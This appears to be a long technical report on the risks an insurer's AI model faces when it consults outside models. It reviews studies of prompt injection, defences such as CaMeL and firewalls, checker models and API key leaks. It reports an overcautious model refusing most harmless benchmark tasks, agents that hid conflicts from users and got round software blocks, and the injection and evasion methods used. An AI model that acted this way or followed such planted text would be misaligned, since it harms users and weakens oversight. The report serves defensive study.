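Claude Code's auto mode, running with models from other vendors, was one of the settings that failed against the malicious router. It did much better against prompt injection in a 2026 test that Trajectory Labs ran with Anthropic's own models. Anthropic commissioned the test and published the results while announcing that auto mode would become the default, so it had a commercial interest in a good result.

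Claude Code's auto mode replaces most requests for the user's approval with an automated check. A classifier trained to tell safe actions from dangerous ones examines each tool call before it runs, and other software scans incoming text for planted instructions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Trajectory Labs wrote 72 prompt injection scenarios, kept them from Anthropic and ran each one ten times. An attack counted as successful if it led to an action that could do the user irreversible harm, such as data theft, financial fraud or phishing. The comparison system was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, with and without its automatic review.

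| Models | Attack success with the automated check | Attack success without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% | 19.03% |

These percentages are consistent with 720 attempts per model. If that was the number, the average of 0.09% for the three Claude models means about two successes in 2,160 attempts with no automated check. Nearly all the resistance in this test therefore came from the models themselves, so the test can show little about what auto mode adds. The success rate is still much lower than in the 2025 results, although the attacks differ too much for a direct comparison.

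The 720 attempts were ten runs each of 72 scenarios, and runs of the same scenario are not independent. Counting only the 72 scenarios, the absence of any successes puts the true success rate below about 4%, with 95% confidence. If all 720 attempts were independent, that limit would be about 0.4%. Neither limit applies to other kinds of attack. Trajectory Labs had also tuned the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so the test does not show how well the newer models would resist an attacker who kept adjusting the attack until it worked on them.

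The planted instructions reached the models through text returned by tools and through web pages viewed in a browser. The test is relevant to the insurer because an outside model's reply would also arrive as text returned by a tool, but Anthropic does not mention any scenario in which that text came from another model. The test also did not cover false information, so an assistant that repeated a planted lie to its user but did nothing else would have passed.

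One of Anthropic's staff joked about "defeating the lethal trifecta", a reference to Willison's warnings about this kind of theft. Willison (2026) responded that he would love to believe it but wanted more independent confirmation. He accepted that auto mode is safer than asking people to approve every step, but he doubted that it would stop attacks that look like ordinary work. He imagined a software package whose instructions include downloading some model files with a malicious tool before running the tests, and could not see how any version of auto mode would catch it. The same disguise worked in the README experiments. He also pointed out that auto mode had let through 11% of dangerous commands in a separate study in the same announcement.

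Some evidence already supported his view. In July 2026 the AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* described a way to run an attacker's code through Claude Code in auto mode and through Codex with its automatic review. The attacker planted instructions across the source code of a software library, and they took effect when someone asked an agent to check that library for security flaws. The attack worked with Claude Sonnet 5, one of the three Claude models that resisted every attempt in the commissioned test. A proof of concept doesn't give a success rate, but it shows that the 72 scenarios left out at least one kind of prompt injection that works.

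Later in August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger got malicious code past Claude Opus 5 in auto mode. Claude Code downloaded and unpacked an archive, then ran a harmless-looking program that loaded a malicious file from it. Crosley, in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, reports that the attack worked in three of five runs, and that a variant worked in three of five runs in one configuration and four of five in another. In a few runs Claude noticed the malware, but auto mode blocked the command that would have stopped it.

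Willison first described this as an attack on auto mode's protection against prompt injection, then agreed with a reader that it wasn't a classic injection, because the model never followed a malicious instruction. The attack does not contradict the 0% result on injection, but malware that runs on a user's computer does the same harm either way. For the insurer, the equivalent danger is a reply that contains no suspicious instruction but leads the assistant to a harmful file or website through a normal step in its work.

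### Wrong answers without an attacker

An outside model can also mislead an assistant by being wrong. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 418 factual questions without tools, using only their own knowledge. On average, the models answered 54.7% correctly, with a range from 37.6% to 69.5%. Many of the questions concern facts that change over time, which are hard to answer from memory. The figure doesn't separate wrong guesses from admissions of ignorance, which matters because the insurer's assistant can handle "I don't know" much more safely than a confident mistake.

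In the main experiment, researchers at Seoul National University measured how an agent handles a mistake in information it receives. This study is the closest of the group to a true consultation, because in one part the agent asked another language model to read documents for it. The agent had to summarise three named documents from a set of 45 papers and novels. For each document, it could call a sub-agent, a model that carries out a delegated task, which returned a five-sentence summary without the original text. The researchers had drafted these summaries with one of OpenAI's models and replaced one main claim with a false one. In the summary of a famous paper on language models, for instance, they changed the method the paper introduced.

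Similar tests used web search, with a plausible wrong answer substituted in the results, and a code executor, with the numbers changed in the output of 300 arithmetic problems. The main tests were repeated three times. The adoption rate is how often the false content ended up in the agent's final answer. The override rate is the adoption rate for questions that the model had answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three tries.

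| What the agent consulted | Correct without it | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

An assistant that rejected everything unfamiliar would gain nothing from asking, so adoption alone is not a fault. The override rate is more worrying because it measures how often the consultation turned a right answer into a wrong one. For example, all 14 models answered correctly without searching that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several named a monkey called Albert II after reading the altered results.

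Individual results differed widely from the sub-agent's average. Gemma 4 31B adopted 22.5% of the false claims, while the smaller Gemma 4 12B adopted 61.4%. The task mattered even more. When agents answered questions about a long document using a sub-agent's report on it, they adopted the false claim 94.7% of the time on average, and the override rate was 91.9%. The insurer does something similar if it sends a long policy to an outside model and asks a single question about it. The whole answer then depends on one claim, and the assistant has little else to compare it with.

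Resistance to prompt injection does not protect a model from false information. Yang and colleagues ran a smaller version of the search test on four stronger models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. All four adopted the plausible wrong answer about half the time, and their override rates were between 33% and 40%. Claude Sonnet 5 did so even though it withstood every injection attempt in the Trajectory Labs test while running in auto mode. A false date or name in a search result is harder to catch than an injected instruction because it looks just like a true one.

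Agents that adopted a false search result or calculation rarely warned the user. They did so in 4.2% of their final answers, or 1.5% excluding one model that warned unusually often. When two Qwen models adopted a wrong calculation, the reasoning they wrote before answering mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of runs. In most of those runs, the reasoning even contained the correct number. An insurer that keeps its assistant's reasoning could therefore find warnings in it that customers never received.

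### Whether the source makes a difference

Yang and colleagues also come closer to a fair comparison between tools and users. They gave six models the same false content as tool output, as information from the user, or as background text. For the sub-agent's summaries, the models adopted the false claim at similar rates, 39.0% of the time from the tool and 36.7% from the user. For calculations, the rates were 40.2% from the tool and 1.8% from the user. The models seem to have deferred to a program that does arithmetic, but not to other models in general. The conditions also differed in whether the agent could call tools, so the labelled source may not explain the whole gap.

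A different kind of experiment draws on the psychologist Solomon Asch's finding in the 1950s that people often repeat an obviously wrong answer after a group has given it. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, put 12 open-weight models in a similar position. Each model read a question with one correct answer, along with the same wrong answer from seven simulated participants. The questions came from nine sets, including science exams and logic puzzles. Only the description of the participants changed. The table gives the share of trials in which the model switched from its own answer to theirs.

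| How the prompt described the seven participants | Model adopted their wrong answer |
|---|---|
| No description | 13.3% |
| AI assistants, like the model itself | 17.4% |
| Humans | 11.8% |
| Models from the same family | 16.4% |
| GPT models | 6.9% |
| Members of the model's own group, named after a color | 16.4% |
| Members of the other color group | 4.2% |
| Safety-aligned | 19.6% |
| Not safety-aligned | 6.2% |

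A vendor's name seems to change how often models follow a wrong answer. The models followed participants described as GPT models about half as often as those with no description. Ten of the 12 models followed participants from their own family more often, but the increase was not statistically significant. GPT was the only rival name tested, so the result may not apply to other vendors. Meaningless color groups had an even larger effect, which suggests that the models were reacting to being told that a participant was an outsider rather than to anything they knew about GPT.

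Soffer and colleagues note that the models gave the outsiders' answer less weight without checking it, so the lower figure is not evidence of good judgement. A model that does this might be just as likely to reject a correct answer. The safety label is more troubling because anyone can write it, and a hostile reply could gain influence just by describing its author as safety-aligned.

The effects mostly disappeared when the researchers told the models to reason step by step before answering. The models then followed participants with no description in 6.7% of trials, and whether a participant shared the model's group no longer made a significant difference on average. However, reasoning may also make models ignore good advice, which is a failure too if a company is paying an outside model for it. *LLMs Trust Their Own* cites an earlier experiment, *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026),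 in which models answered a question, read six simulated replies and answered again. In that experiment, reasoning made models less likely to follow a wrong consensus but also less likely to accept a correct one.

Seven unanimous participants also exert a different kind of pressure than a single outside model does. The insurer's assistant usually receives one reply, which it requested, often on a question where its own model has low confidence. The peer-pressure results are therefore better evidence that labels matter than evidence of how often a real assistant would adopt a mistake.

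Stated confidence ought to matter more than a name, and we can calculate by how much. Suppose that the insurer's own model is 80% sure that the policy covers the floor, which is odds of 4 to 1, and that the outside model disagrees. If the outside model is right with probability *x* on such yes-or-no questions, and the two models' errors are independent, then

new odds = old odds × (1 − *x*) / *x*

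If an outside model that is right 60% of the time disagrees with the assistant, the assistant's confidence should fall only to about 73%, so it should keep its answer. If the outside model is right 90% of the time, the assistant's confidence should fall to about 31%, so it should switch. If both models learned from similar text, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the formula no longer holds without adjustment.

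*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) compares models with an ideal of this kind. A model chose between two answers, received advice from another language model along with the percentage chance that the advice was correct, and could then change its answer. Models were too confident in their first choices and not confident enough when criticized. An assistant with this weakness could give up a correct answer because a mediocre outside model disagreed with it.

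Agents that search the web make even less use of such numbers. Yang and colleagues attached reliability scores to false search results and told six models to take them into account. The models adopted the false answer 75.4% of the time with no score, 73.7% with a score of 0.95, and 71.5% with a score of 0.10. The gap was slightly wider when the scores were words, with adoption at 74.9% for "High" and 70.3% for "Low". The researchers did not repeat this with the sub-agent, so an outside model's stated confidence might have more influence than a search result's score. But if the insurer's assistant treats the two alike, a warning that the reply is probably wrong would change what it tells the customer in only about one case in twenty.

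## Experiments on checking an answer before using it

An assistant's own model makes poor use of warnings about a doubtful answer, so the insurer needs checks that do not depend on that model's judgement. Ordinary software can run many of these checks, and it applies the same rule every time. It makes sense to start with the checks that need the least time and computing, because they remove material that could mislead the models and people who do the more demanding checks later.

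### Format, length and permitted fields

The insurer can ask for replies in a fixed format and reject any that its software cannot read. This catches answers that break off halfway and error messages sent in place of an answer. A length limit reduces the work of later checks and leaves less room for planted text. Neither check tests meaning, so "the policy covers the floor" and "the policy excludes the floor" both pass.

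A stricter design lists the fields a reply may contain and the values each may hold. For the kitchen floor, the insurer might accept four fields: a decision ("covered", "not covered" or "unclear"), a clause number, a reason from a list, and the reference number of an ombudsman's decision. None of these fields can hold a next step, so the suggestion to email a repair firm never gets through.

Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2025), in *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks*, tested a design of this kind on conversations between a user's assistant and a company's agent. One model converts each incoming message into fields. Ordinary software then deletes any field that is not on a list of allowed fields and checks that prices are numbers and dates are dates. It also replaces names with labels, so a hotel called "ignore previous instructions" would reach the assistant only as hotel_3.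 Even if an attacker fools the converting model, the software still checks its output. A second firewall makes the user's data less specific before the assistant reads it, for instance by replacing a home address with a region.

The researchers ran 864 attacks in travel planning, property and insurance, using a benchmark that one of the lead authors had helped to write. The privacy attacks were meant to get personal details out of the assistant, and the security attacks were meant to change its choices or make it misuse its tools. The table gives the results for GPT-5 in travel planning.

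| Firewalls in use | Privacy attacks that succeeded | Security attacks that succeeded | Share of the task completed under security attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.5% | 55.3% | 95.4% |
| User's data only | 29.3% | 30.8% | 98.7% |
| Incoming messages only | 20.7% | 1.1% | 94.5% |
| Both | 7.8% | 3.3% | 97.0% |

The firewall on incoming messages accounted for nearly all of the reduction in successful security attacks. The difference between success rates of 1.1% and 3.3% is probably due to chance, since that is one success versus three in about 92 attempts. The firewalls did not make GPT-5 less useful, but Gemini 2.5 Pro completed about 87% of its travel tasks with them and 90% without.

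About three-quarters of the security attacks that still worked, mostly in the insurance tests, were a kind of upselling, in which the company's agent offered real products and add-ons that the user did not need. These offers fitted the permitted fields. False prices and ratings would pass too. Abdelnabi and colleagues concede that their firewall may make a false offer harder to doubt, because it removes the pushy language that could have raised suspicion.

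In the insurer's case, a reply of "covered" with a real clause number passes validation whether the hose burst or had dripped for a month. The insurer also loses the explanation, which is part of what it pays the provider for. The design suits travel and insurance because their vocabulary is fairly predictable, and the researchers expect it to work less well where more of the answer must be free text.

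### Links, images and planted instructions

If the insurer lets prose through, its software should remove images and turn links into plain text before the customer's browser loads anything. This stops images from leaking data and exposes disguised links. The insurer can still give the customer a useful link by looking up the ombudsman's reference number and building the address itself. The check has to run on the finished combined answer, because the assistant's model could reassemble a link from text that looked harmless earlier. The check doesn't catch a fraudster's phone number or a link to an approved site that forwards visitors elsewhere.

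Prose can also contain instructions aimed at the assistant. Developers can install filters that scan incoming text for them, and these filters do well in standard tests, which reuse the same attack wording. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) used attacks that adapt. Over six rounds, a model rewrote each attack, given only how often earlier versions had worked. A real attacker could get the same information by counting the documents that arrive at the fake repair firm. The table shows how often attacks succeeded against an agent running GPT-4o-mini, an old and fairly weak model.

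| Defence | How it works | Fixed attack | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | A classifier screens incoming text | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | A classifier screens incoming text | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | A model removes suspicious passages | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT | Software limits the agent to planned actions, and a model looks for conflicting instructions | 2.6% | 6.4% |

PIGuard and ProtectAI also cut the number of harmless tasks that agents completed by a quarter to a half, because they removed text the agents needed. A good score can come from the model rather than the filter. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the fixed attack worked only 0.3% of the time with no defence, so a vendor could test a useless filter on that model and report near-perfect protection.

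Usefulness scores taken during an attack can also mislead. AutoDojo builds on an earlier benchmark, AgentDojo, in which one task is to pay a bill. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) points out that the planted instruction replaces the text of the bill, so even an agent that ignores the instruction cannot finish the task. The scores therefore combine usefulness lost because of the defence with losses that no defence could prevent. The losses for PIGuard and ProtectAI avoid this problem because they come from runs without an attack.

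Attacks worked best when the user left the choice of action open, as in a request to do everything on a to-do list. Against PIGuard, the adapted attack succeeded in 54.2% of such cases, compared with 17.3% when the user specified the action and all its details. The insurer should therefore tell its assistant to find out whether the clause covers the floor, rather than to carry out whatever the outside model recommends.

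### Separating text from actions

The insurer can set the assistant's steps before the reply arrives, rather than try to recognise hostile text in it. CaMeL, a research system from 2025, does this by implementing the dual-model pattern. The privileged model writes a short program, for instance to fetch the clause, consult the outside model and show the customer the result. An interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, planted text can then alter only the value stored in a variable, so a hostile reply could not add a step that sends an email.

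As in the plain dual-model pattern, a false answer of "covered" can still trigger a payment if the program allows it. CaMeL can also enforce policies on what data each tool may receive, but developers have to write them.

Ma and colleagues found CaMeL the most effective overall of the ten defences they tested, but it also reduced task completion the most on four of the five models. Progent and ROPE had a smaller effect, lowering task completion by at most seven percentage points. They kept the attack success rate to 11% or less, whether the user had specified the action or left it open. ROPE comes from largely the same research group as AutoDojo, so an independent test of it would be useful.

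CaMeL's protection can fail when one agent passes work to another. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with three agents, each running CaMeL with GPT-5.2. A coordinating agent had a database agent fetch details of job applicants, then asked a messaging agent to send a summary to a colleague. The database contained a planted instruction to email the details to an outside address. The planning models of the coordinating and database agents never received that text. But the coordinating agent's program pasted the summary into its request to the messaging agent, whose planning model treated the whole request as trusted and added the outside email to its plan.

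The researchers call this boundary laundering. An insurer that assigns consultations to one agent and email to another runs this risk. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that contains text from a tool. They compared the designs on five models, with 949 attacks per model in each configuration.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
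|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Most of the average improvement comes from two older models. Nearly all attacks on the two strongest models failed even without help from multi-CaMeL, so this benchmark can show little about what it adds to them. Every attack that succeeded against the separate CaMeL agents used boundary laundering, which is better evidence for the remedy than the small drop from 0.2% to zero. The interpreter can still miss some indirect ways untrusted text influences a value. One author works at AI Sequrity Company and also co-wrote the original CaMeL paper.

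CaMeL makes agents less flexible. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, putting CaMeL in each agent reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered the share by another 3.2 points on average and by another 0.85 points for those two models. Most failures occurred because the planning model had to write its whole program before the tools returned any results. The insurer's assistant would have the same problem if the outside model replied that the answer depends on a plumber's report and the program had no step for fetching one.

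In *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer*, Han (2026) examined where attacks stop when agents have only ordinary defences. In each of 900 runs, an agent with a valid login tried to get a target agent to install a program that would later hand over files. The targets combined three agent programs with five models from Chinese companies.

| What happened | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The model refused, or did only the harmless part | 50.1% |
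| The model began the harmful task, then stopped on its own | 13.8% |
| The model complied, but the agent's software blocked the action | 9.1% |
| The attack succeeded | 27.0% |

The 27.0% figure is not an estimate of everyday risk, because Han tuned the attack to produce a mix of outcomes. The breakdown of those outcomes is more useful, because a plain success rate would count runs in which the software intervened as if the model had behaved safely.

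The model often got around those blocks by writing the file another way, such as through the command line. Similarly, if the insurer's email tool blocks a message to an unlisted repair firm, the assistant might tell the customer to send the documents herself. A rule about recipients therefore has to cover the text of the answer as well as the email tool.

Warning labels had a surprisingly large effect on whether attacks succeeded. Hermes, one of the agent programs, labels messages from other agents as untrusted, and attacks on it succeeded 12% of the time, against 24% and 45% for the other two. When Han replaced the label with neutral wording in one combination of attack and model, the success rate rose from zero to 60%. Adding a warning to text from tools cut the success rate from 95% to zero. Each figure in these label tests comes from only 20 runs. Han chose the combination because it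 had shown the largest difference between the agent programs, and did not vary the attack wording.

Ma and colleagues had less success with spotlighting, a related method that marks untrusted text, and count it among the weaker defences. A label adds almost no overhead and the insurer should use one, but its email tool should stay safe even if the model ignores the label.

### Checking the facts

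The insurer holds the policy, so its software can confirm that a quoted clause exists, that the wording matches and that the limit is 30 days. It can also look up the ombudsman's decision by its reference number. These checks catch invented quotations and decisions, but not real decisions that don't support the claim or correct quotations that the outside model has misapplied, for instance by calling a slow leak sudden.

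A reply can also be accurate but answer a different question from the one asked. In the maintenance tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that agents unable to get data for the requested machine or dates sometimes returned data for nearby ones, and the program that had called them continued anyway. An outside model that cannot find this year's policy wording might answer from last year's. The insurer can require the model to name the edition it used and compare that with the customer's file, though the model may repeat the edition named in the question without checking which one it used.

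Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest checking for false values in valid fields by comparing numbers with a trusted source and flagging implausible ones, such as €30 a night for a five-star hotel in central Paris. The insurer could do this with repair costs, but it cannot look up whether this clause covers this hose.

### Checking by a second model

Deciding whether a clause supports an answer takes judgement, and companies often give the job to another model. Suppose that 10% of the outside model's replies are wrong, and that the checker rejects 80% of wrong replies and 5% of right ones. If *w* is the share of replies that are wrong, *d* the share of wrong replies that the checker rejects and *f* the share of right replies that it rejects, then

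share of accepted replies that are wrong = *w*(1 − *d*) / [*w*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *w*)(1 − *f*)]

The table shows this calculation for 1,000 replies. It also covers a checker that makes many of the same mistakes as the outside model and so rejects only 40% of wrong replies.

| Out of 1,000 replies | Checker rejects 80% of wrong replies | Checker rejects 40% of wrong replies |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong replies accepted | 20 | 60 |
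| Right replies accepted | 855 | 855 |
| Right replies rejected | 45 | 45 |
| Share of accepted replies that are wrong | 2.3% | 6.6% |

These rates are invented, but real checkers can accept more wrong answers and reject more right ones. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automatic checkers, cites a test on mathematics problems in which a model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. At those rates, about 4.3% of the replies the insurer accepted would be wrong, and it would discard 146 right replies for every 1,000 it checked. Another checker accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. If a vendor advertises only how many errors its checker catches, the insurer also needs to know how many right answers it rejects.

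There is good evidence that different models make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected from random guessing among the three wrong options. In a larger comparison of 349 models, mostly on questions with ten options, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected from random guessing.

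The 60% figure gives some idea of how realistic the 40% rejection rate is. Suppose the checker answers each question itself and rejects any reply that differs from its own. If it were wrong on every question that the outside model got wrong, and gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, it would reject 40% of wrong replies. If it were wrong on only half of those questions, it would reject 70%. It would reject fewer wrong replies to yes-or-no questions, such as whether the policy covers the floor, because there is only one wrong answer and two mistaken models always agree.

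Choosing a checker from a different vendor helps less than one might expect. After allowing for other factors, Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only about two percentage points more often than two from different companies in the 71-model comparison, and about seven points more often in the larger one. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, so a stronger checker makes fewer mistakes, but the ones it makes are more likely to match the outside model's. Models sold under different brands may even be the same underlying model. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

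Some of the shared errors may come from faulty test questions. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models gave the same supposedly wrong answer to one question, and 36 of them did so on six more. The paper attributes some of this agreement to flawed questions, so the 60% may be a little too high. The models in both studies are also old. If the link with accuracy still holds, the errors of today's models will overlap more, but the insurer would have to test that on its own questions.

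*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) tests a checker separately on its own answers, on answers from related models and on answers from other model families. The insurer could run the same test on old claims that its staff have already decided.

Adding more checkers quickly brings diminishing returns. *Checking the Checkers* cites an estimate that nine leading models used as judges provide about as much information as two independent votes. Asking one model repeatedly can be even worse. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) collected 50 answers per question. On 77% of the graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, and 48% of those confident answers were wrong. A smaller, exploratory comparison found that GPT and Claude models shared some of their confident errors.

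*Checking the Checkers* reports that when checkers disagreed about an answer, the answer was usually wrong. The insurer could send those answers to an employee instead of taking a majority vote of the checkers.

A hostile reply can also fool the checker. In tests described in the same review, a single symbol or a stock opening phrase could be enough to get an answer accepted. Such tricks produced false acceptances 80.6% of the time on average with Llama-3-70B and 14.6% with GPT-4o. A minimum length would stop the lone symbol. The insurer can stop the stock phrase by giving the checker only the decision, the clause and the facts, without the outside model's prose.

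### Approval by a person

Payments, claim refusals and emails with customer documents are worth holding until an employee approves them. An employee who knows the business may notice that a repair firm is unfamiliar or doesn't need the whole policy. They are more likely to miss a problem in a plausible request, such as an email to a real firm with one unnecessary attachment.

The model may ask the user to approve something that the software has just blocked. Han observed that Claude Code sometimes asked for explicit permission after its list of sensitive files triggered a refusal. A user who doesn't know about the refusal could easily agree. The insurer's approval screen should therefore state which rule blocked the action. It should also take the recipient and attachments directly from the tool call, because the model's description of them may be wrong.

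A poor checker also wastes employees' limited time. In the worked example, the checker rejects 125 replies in every 1,000, of which 45 are right. If shared errors reduce its detection rate to 40%, it rejects only 85, and more than half of them are right. Reviewers who keep finding false alarms may start to approve replies without checking them properly. They also never see the 20 or 60 wrong replies that the checker accepts, so the insurer needs staff to examine a random sample of accepted replies to estimate how many errors the checker misses.

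### When no usable answer arrives

When the outside model doesn't respond in time, the insurer's software should record that it has no answer, rather than "unclear" or, worse, "not covered". It can repeat the question for a second charge, but it should not automatically repeat an email or payment, because the first attempt may have gone through before the connection failed.

Services that depend on each other fail more often than either does alone. If the assistant is available 99.9% of the time and the outside model 99.5%, and they fail independently, both are available for

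0.999 × 0.995 ≈ 0.994

or about 99.4% of the time. That means about 4.3 hours of interruption in a 30-day month, compared with about 43 minutes for the assistant alone. A compulsory second model that is also available 99.5% of the time brings the total down to about 98.9%. The insurer could skip the check whenever the checker is down, but then anyone able to overload the checker could switch off the protection.

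These figures do not count refusals, because a provider that promptly declines to answer is still available. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks in their security benchmark. They suspect that the model recognised a test built around attacks, so the rate may be much lower in ordinary work. A refusal is usually polite prose that passes a check for format and length, so an assistant that checks only those could report "I can't help with this claim" as a decision on the claim. Requiring a decision field in the response prevents this error.

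Providers can also change the model behind a name without telling customers, and the insurer's measured error rates may then no longer apply. Ding had a similar problem with data from 53 participants in a graduate course, who had not logged the exact model versions or the times of their runs. Nobody could recover these details later. Ding repeated part of the work with dated model versions and again found GPT-4.1 overconfident, but this test used only 48 questions. The insurer can request a dated version where the provider offers one, store the version named in each reply and regularly rerun a fixed set of old claims. The insurer has to trust the provider to name the version correctly, but a sudden change in the answers to the old claims would show that something had changed.

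A fallback provider makes outages rarer. If two outside models are each available 99.5% of the time and fail independently, at least one is available 99.9975% of the time, so the assistant's own 99.9% availability becomes the main limit. The calculation fails if both models sit behind the same intermediary or run in the same data centre, because a single fault could make both unavailable.

Switching providers also sends the customer's information to a different company, so the insurer has to approve the fallback provider's data terms before an outage. It must also keep the fallback separate from the checker. If the insurer normally uses one vendor's model to answer and another's to check, the checking model is the obvious replacement when the answering model fails, but it would then be checking its own answers. If no independent checker is left, the assistant can still show the customer the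 clause and pass her claim to an employee.

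## Tests of ways to keep keys out of the model's reach

The insurer has another bearer key to protect for every outside model it adds, whether to answer questions, check answers or take over during an outage. Thieves steal such keys, and the keys often end up where a model can read them.

### Where a key can end up

*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) describes how one key becomes many copies. A developer writes it into a program, or a user pastes it into a chat. Software then copies it into conversation histories, logs, stored memories and generated code, which companies often keep for a long time. An attacker needs only one of these copies. A long-lived key also works from any computer, so the attacker can use it without returning to the insurer's systems.

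| Place | How the key gets there | Who may then read it |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | A developer writes it into a program or settings file | Anyone with access to the code, including the public if the company publishes it |
| Environment variables (settings that a program reads from the system it runs on) | A developer stores it there to keep it out of the code | Any command that the agent runs in the same environment |
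| The model's context (all the text it receives) | A user pastes it, a developer puts it in the standing instructions, or a tool returns it | Anyone who can get the model to repeat it |
| Tool arguments | The model writes it into a tool call | The tool's operator |
| Logs | Software records whole requests, or commands and their output | Employees, logging vendors, readers of published logs |
| Error messages | Software quotes a failed request in full | The model, and perhaps the user |
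| The forwarded prompt | The assistant sends its whole conversation to an outside model | The provider and any intermediary |

*Agents on Rails* (Kryukov and Petrov, 2026) is a benchmark of how well AI agents work on software built with the web framework Ruby on Rails. In the August round, a model called Muse Spark 1.2 began many of its runs by listing its environment variables, which included the benchmark's key to OpenRouter, an intermediary that sells access to many vendors' models. The output went into the model's context and from there into the transcripts, which the organisers were about to publish. They searched every file and removed the key before releasing all 792 runs.

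Nobody had attacked the model. It seems to have been checking what kind of machine it was running on, as a careful programmer might. An agent normally sends its accumulated context back to its model at every step, so the companies handling those requests would also have received the key as plain text. None of the other models leaked a key, and most never looked at the environment. A company could therefore run several models in such a setup without a leak, then leak a key when it switched to another.

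Many developers store keys this way because they follow their tools' guidance. The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) notes that many frameworks for building agents guide developers to keep keys in unencrypted environment variables. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which proposes a security design for AI agents in healthcare, describes an audit that found keys in command-line setup scripts, in settings files that every user of the machine could read, and in files in the agents' workspaces.

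Kenney and colleagues also cite GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for finding exposed secrets. It counted about 23.8 million secrets in code published on GitHub in 2024. Some of those secrets may have been inactive or fake, and GitGuardian benefits from a high count. But Kenney and colleagues also cite a 2019 academic study that found many secrets on GitHub still worked long after publication.

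Encryption does not always protect a key that has reached a log. According to the OECD's *Flaw in Major AI APIs Exposes Hidden Reasoning and Sensitive Data* (2026), researchers used weaker models to recover keys and passwords from encrypted records of other models' reasoning, including some in public logs.

### Why a model can repeat a secret

A language model receives everything as one stream of text, so it has no separate place for text that it may use but must not repeat. A developer can tell it never to reveal a key, but a user's request or a planted instruction can override that. The insurer's software can search outgoing text for the key, which will catch leaks where the key appears unchanged. An exact search fails if an attacker gets the model to write the key backwards or put a space after each character.

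The provider can receive a secret even if no one tricks the model. For example, a developer at the insurer might put the customer database password in the assistant's standing instructions so that the model can write database queries. If the assistant then forwards its whole context when it sends the question about the burst hose, the provider receives the password and may keep a copy. Forwarding only the clause and the two relevant facts prevents this leak and protects the customer's privacy.

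Including the outside model's key in a prompt to that model does less harm than including other keys, because the provider issued the key and already receives it with every request. But the provider has good reason to guard the system that checks keys more closely than the prompts it stores, which its staff may read when they investigate abuse. If the outside model is an agent, it could also copy the key into a web search.

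### Adding the key after the model has chosen

A vault stores keys and uses them on the assistant's behalf. The insurer's model would receive a list of named connections, which might include "policy advice". To consult the outside model, it writes a tool call with that name and the question. Software outside the model checks that the assistant may use the connection and passes the request to the vault. The vault adds the key and sends the request to the address stored with that name. The reply comes back without the key, so the model can't repeat the key or choose where it is sent.

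*Caging the Agents* keeps keys out of the model's reach with a proxy, a program that runs beside each agent. The agent sends its request to an address on its own machine, and the proxy adds the key, forwards the request to Anthropic and returns the reply. An attacker who takes over the agent can use the proxy but can't copy the key and use it elsewhere. The proxy also limits how often the agent calls, which addresses it can reach and how much it can send.

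*IACT* (2025), a white paper about the commercial agent system kragent.ai, adds a method for services that nobody has connected in advance. The agent builds a small temporary web app, and the user types the key into it. The app keeps the key in memory while it does the job, then erases it, and the model does not receive the key. But because the model builds the app, planted instructions could lead it to build one that sends the key to an attacker. A vault with fixed connections avoids this risk because its developers write the code that handles keys.

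With all these designs, an attacker can still persuade the assistant to make a call that the insurer does not want. A hostile reply might tell it to ask the outside model a follow-up question and include the customer's bank details "for verification". The assistant names the usual connection, the vault adds the right key, and the bank details go to the provider. A size limit would not stop this because bank details are short. Like Hardy's compiler, the vault uses its authority for a request whose real source it cannot identify.

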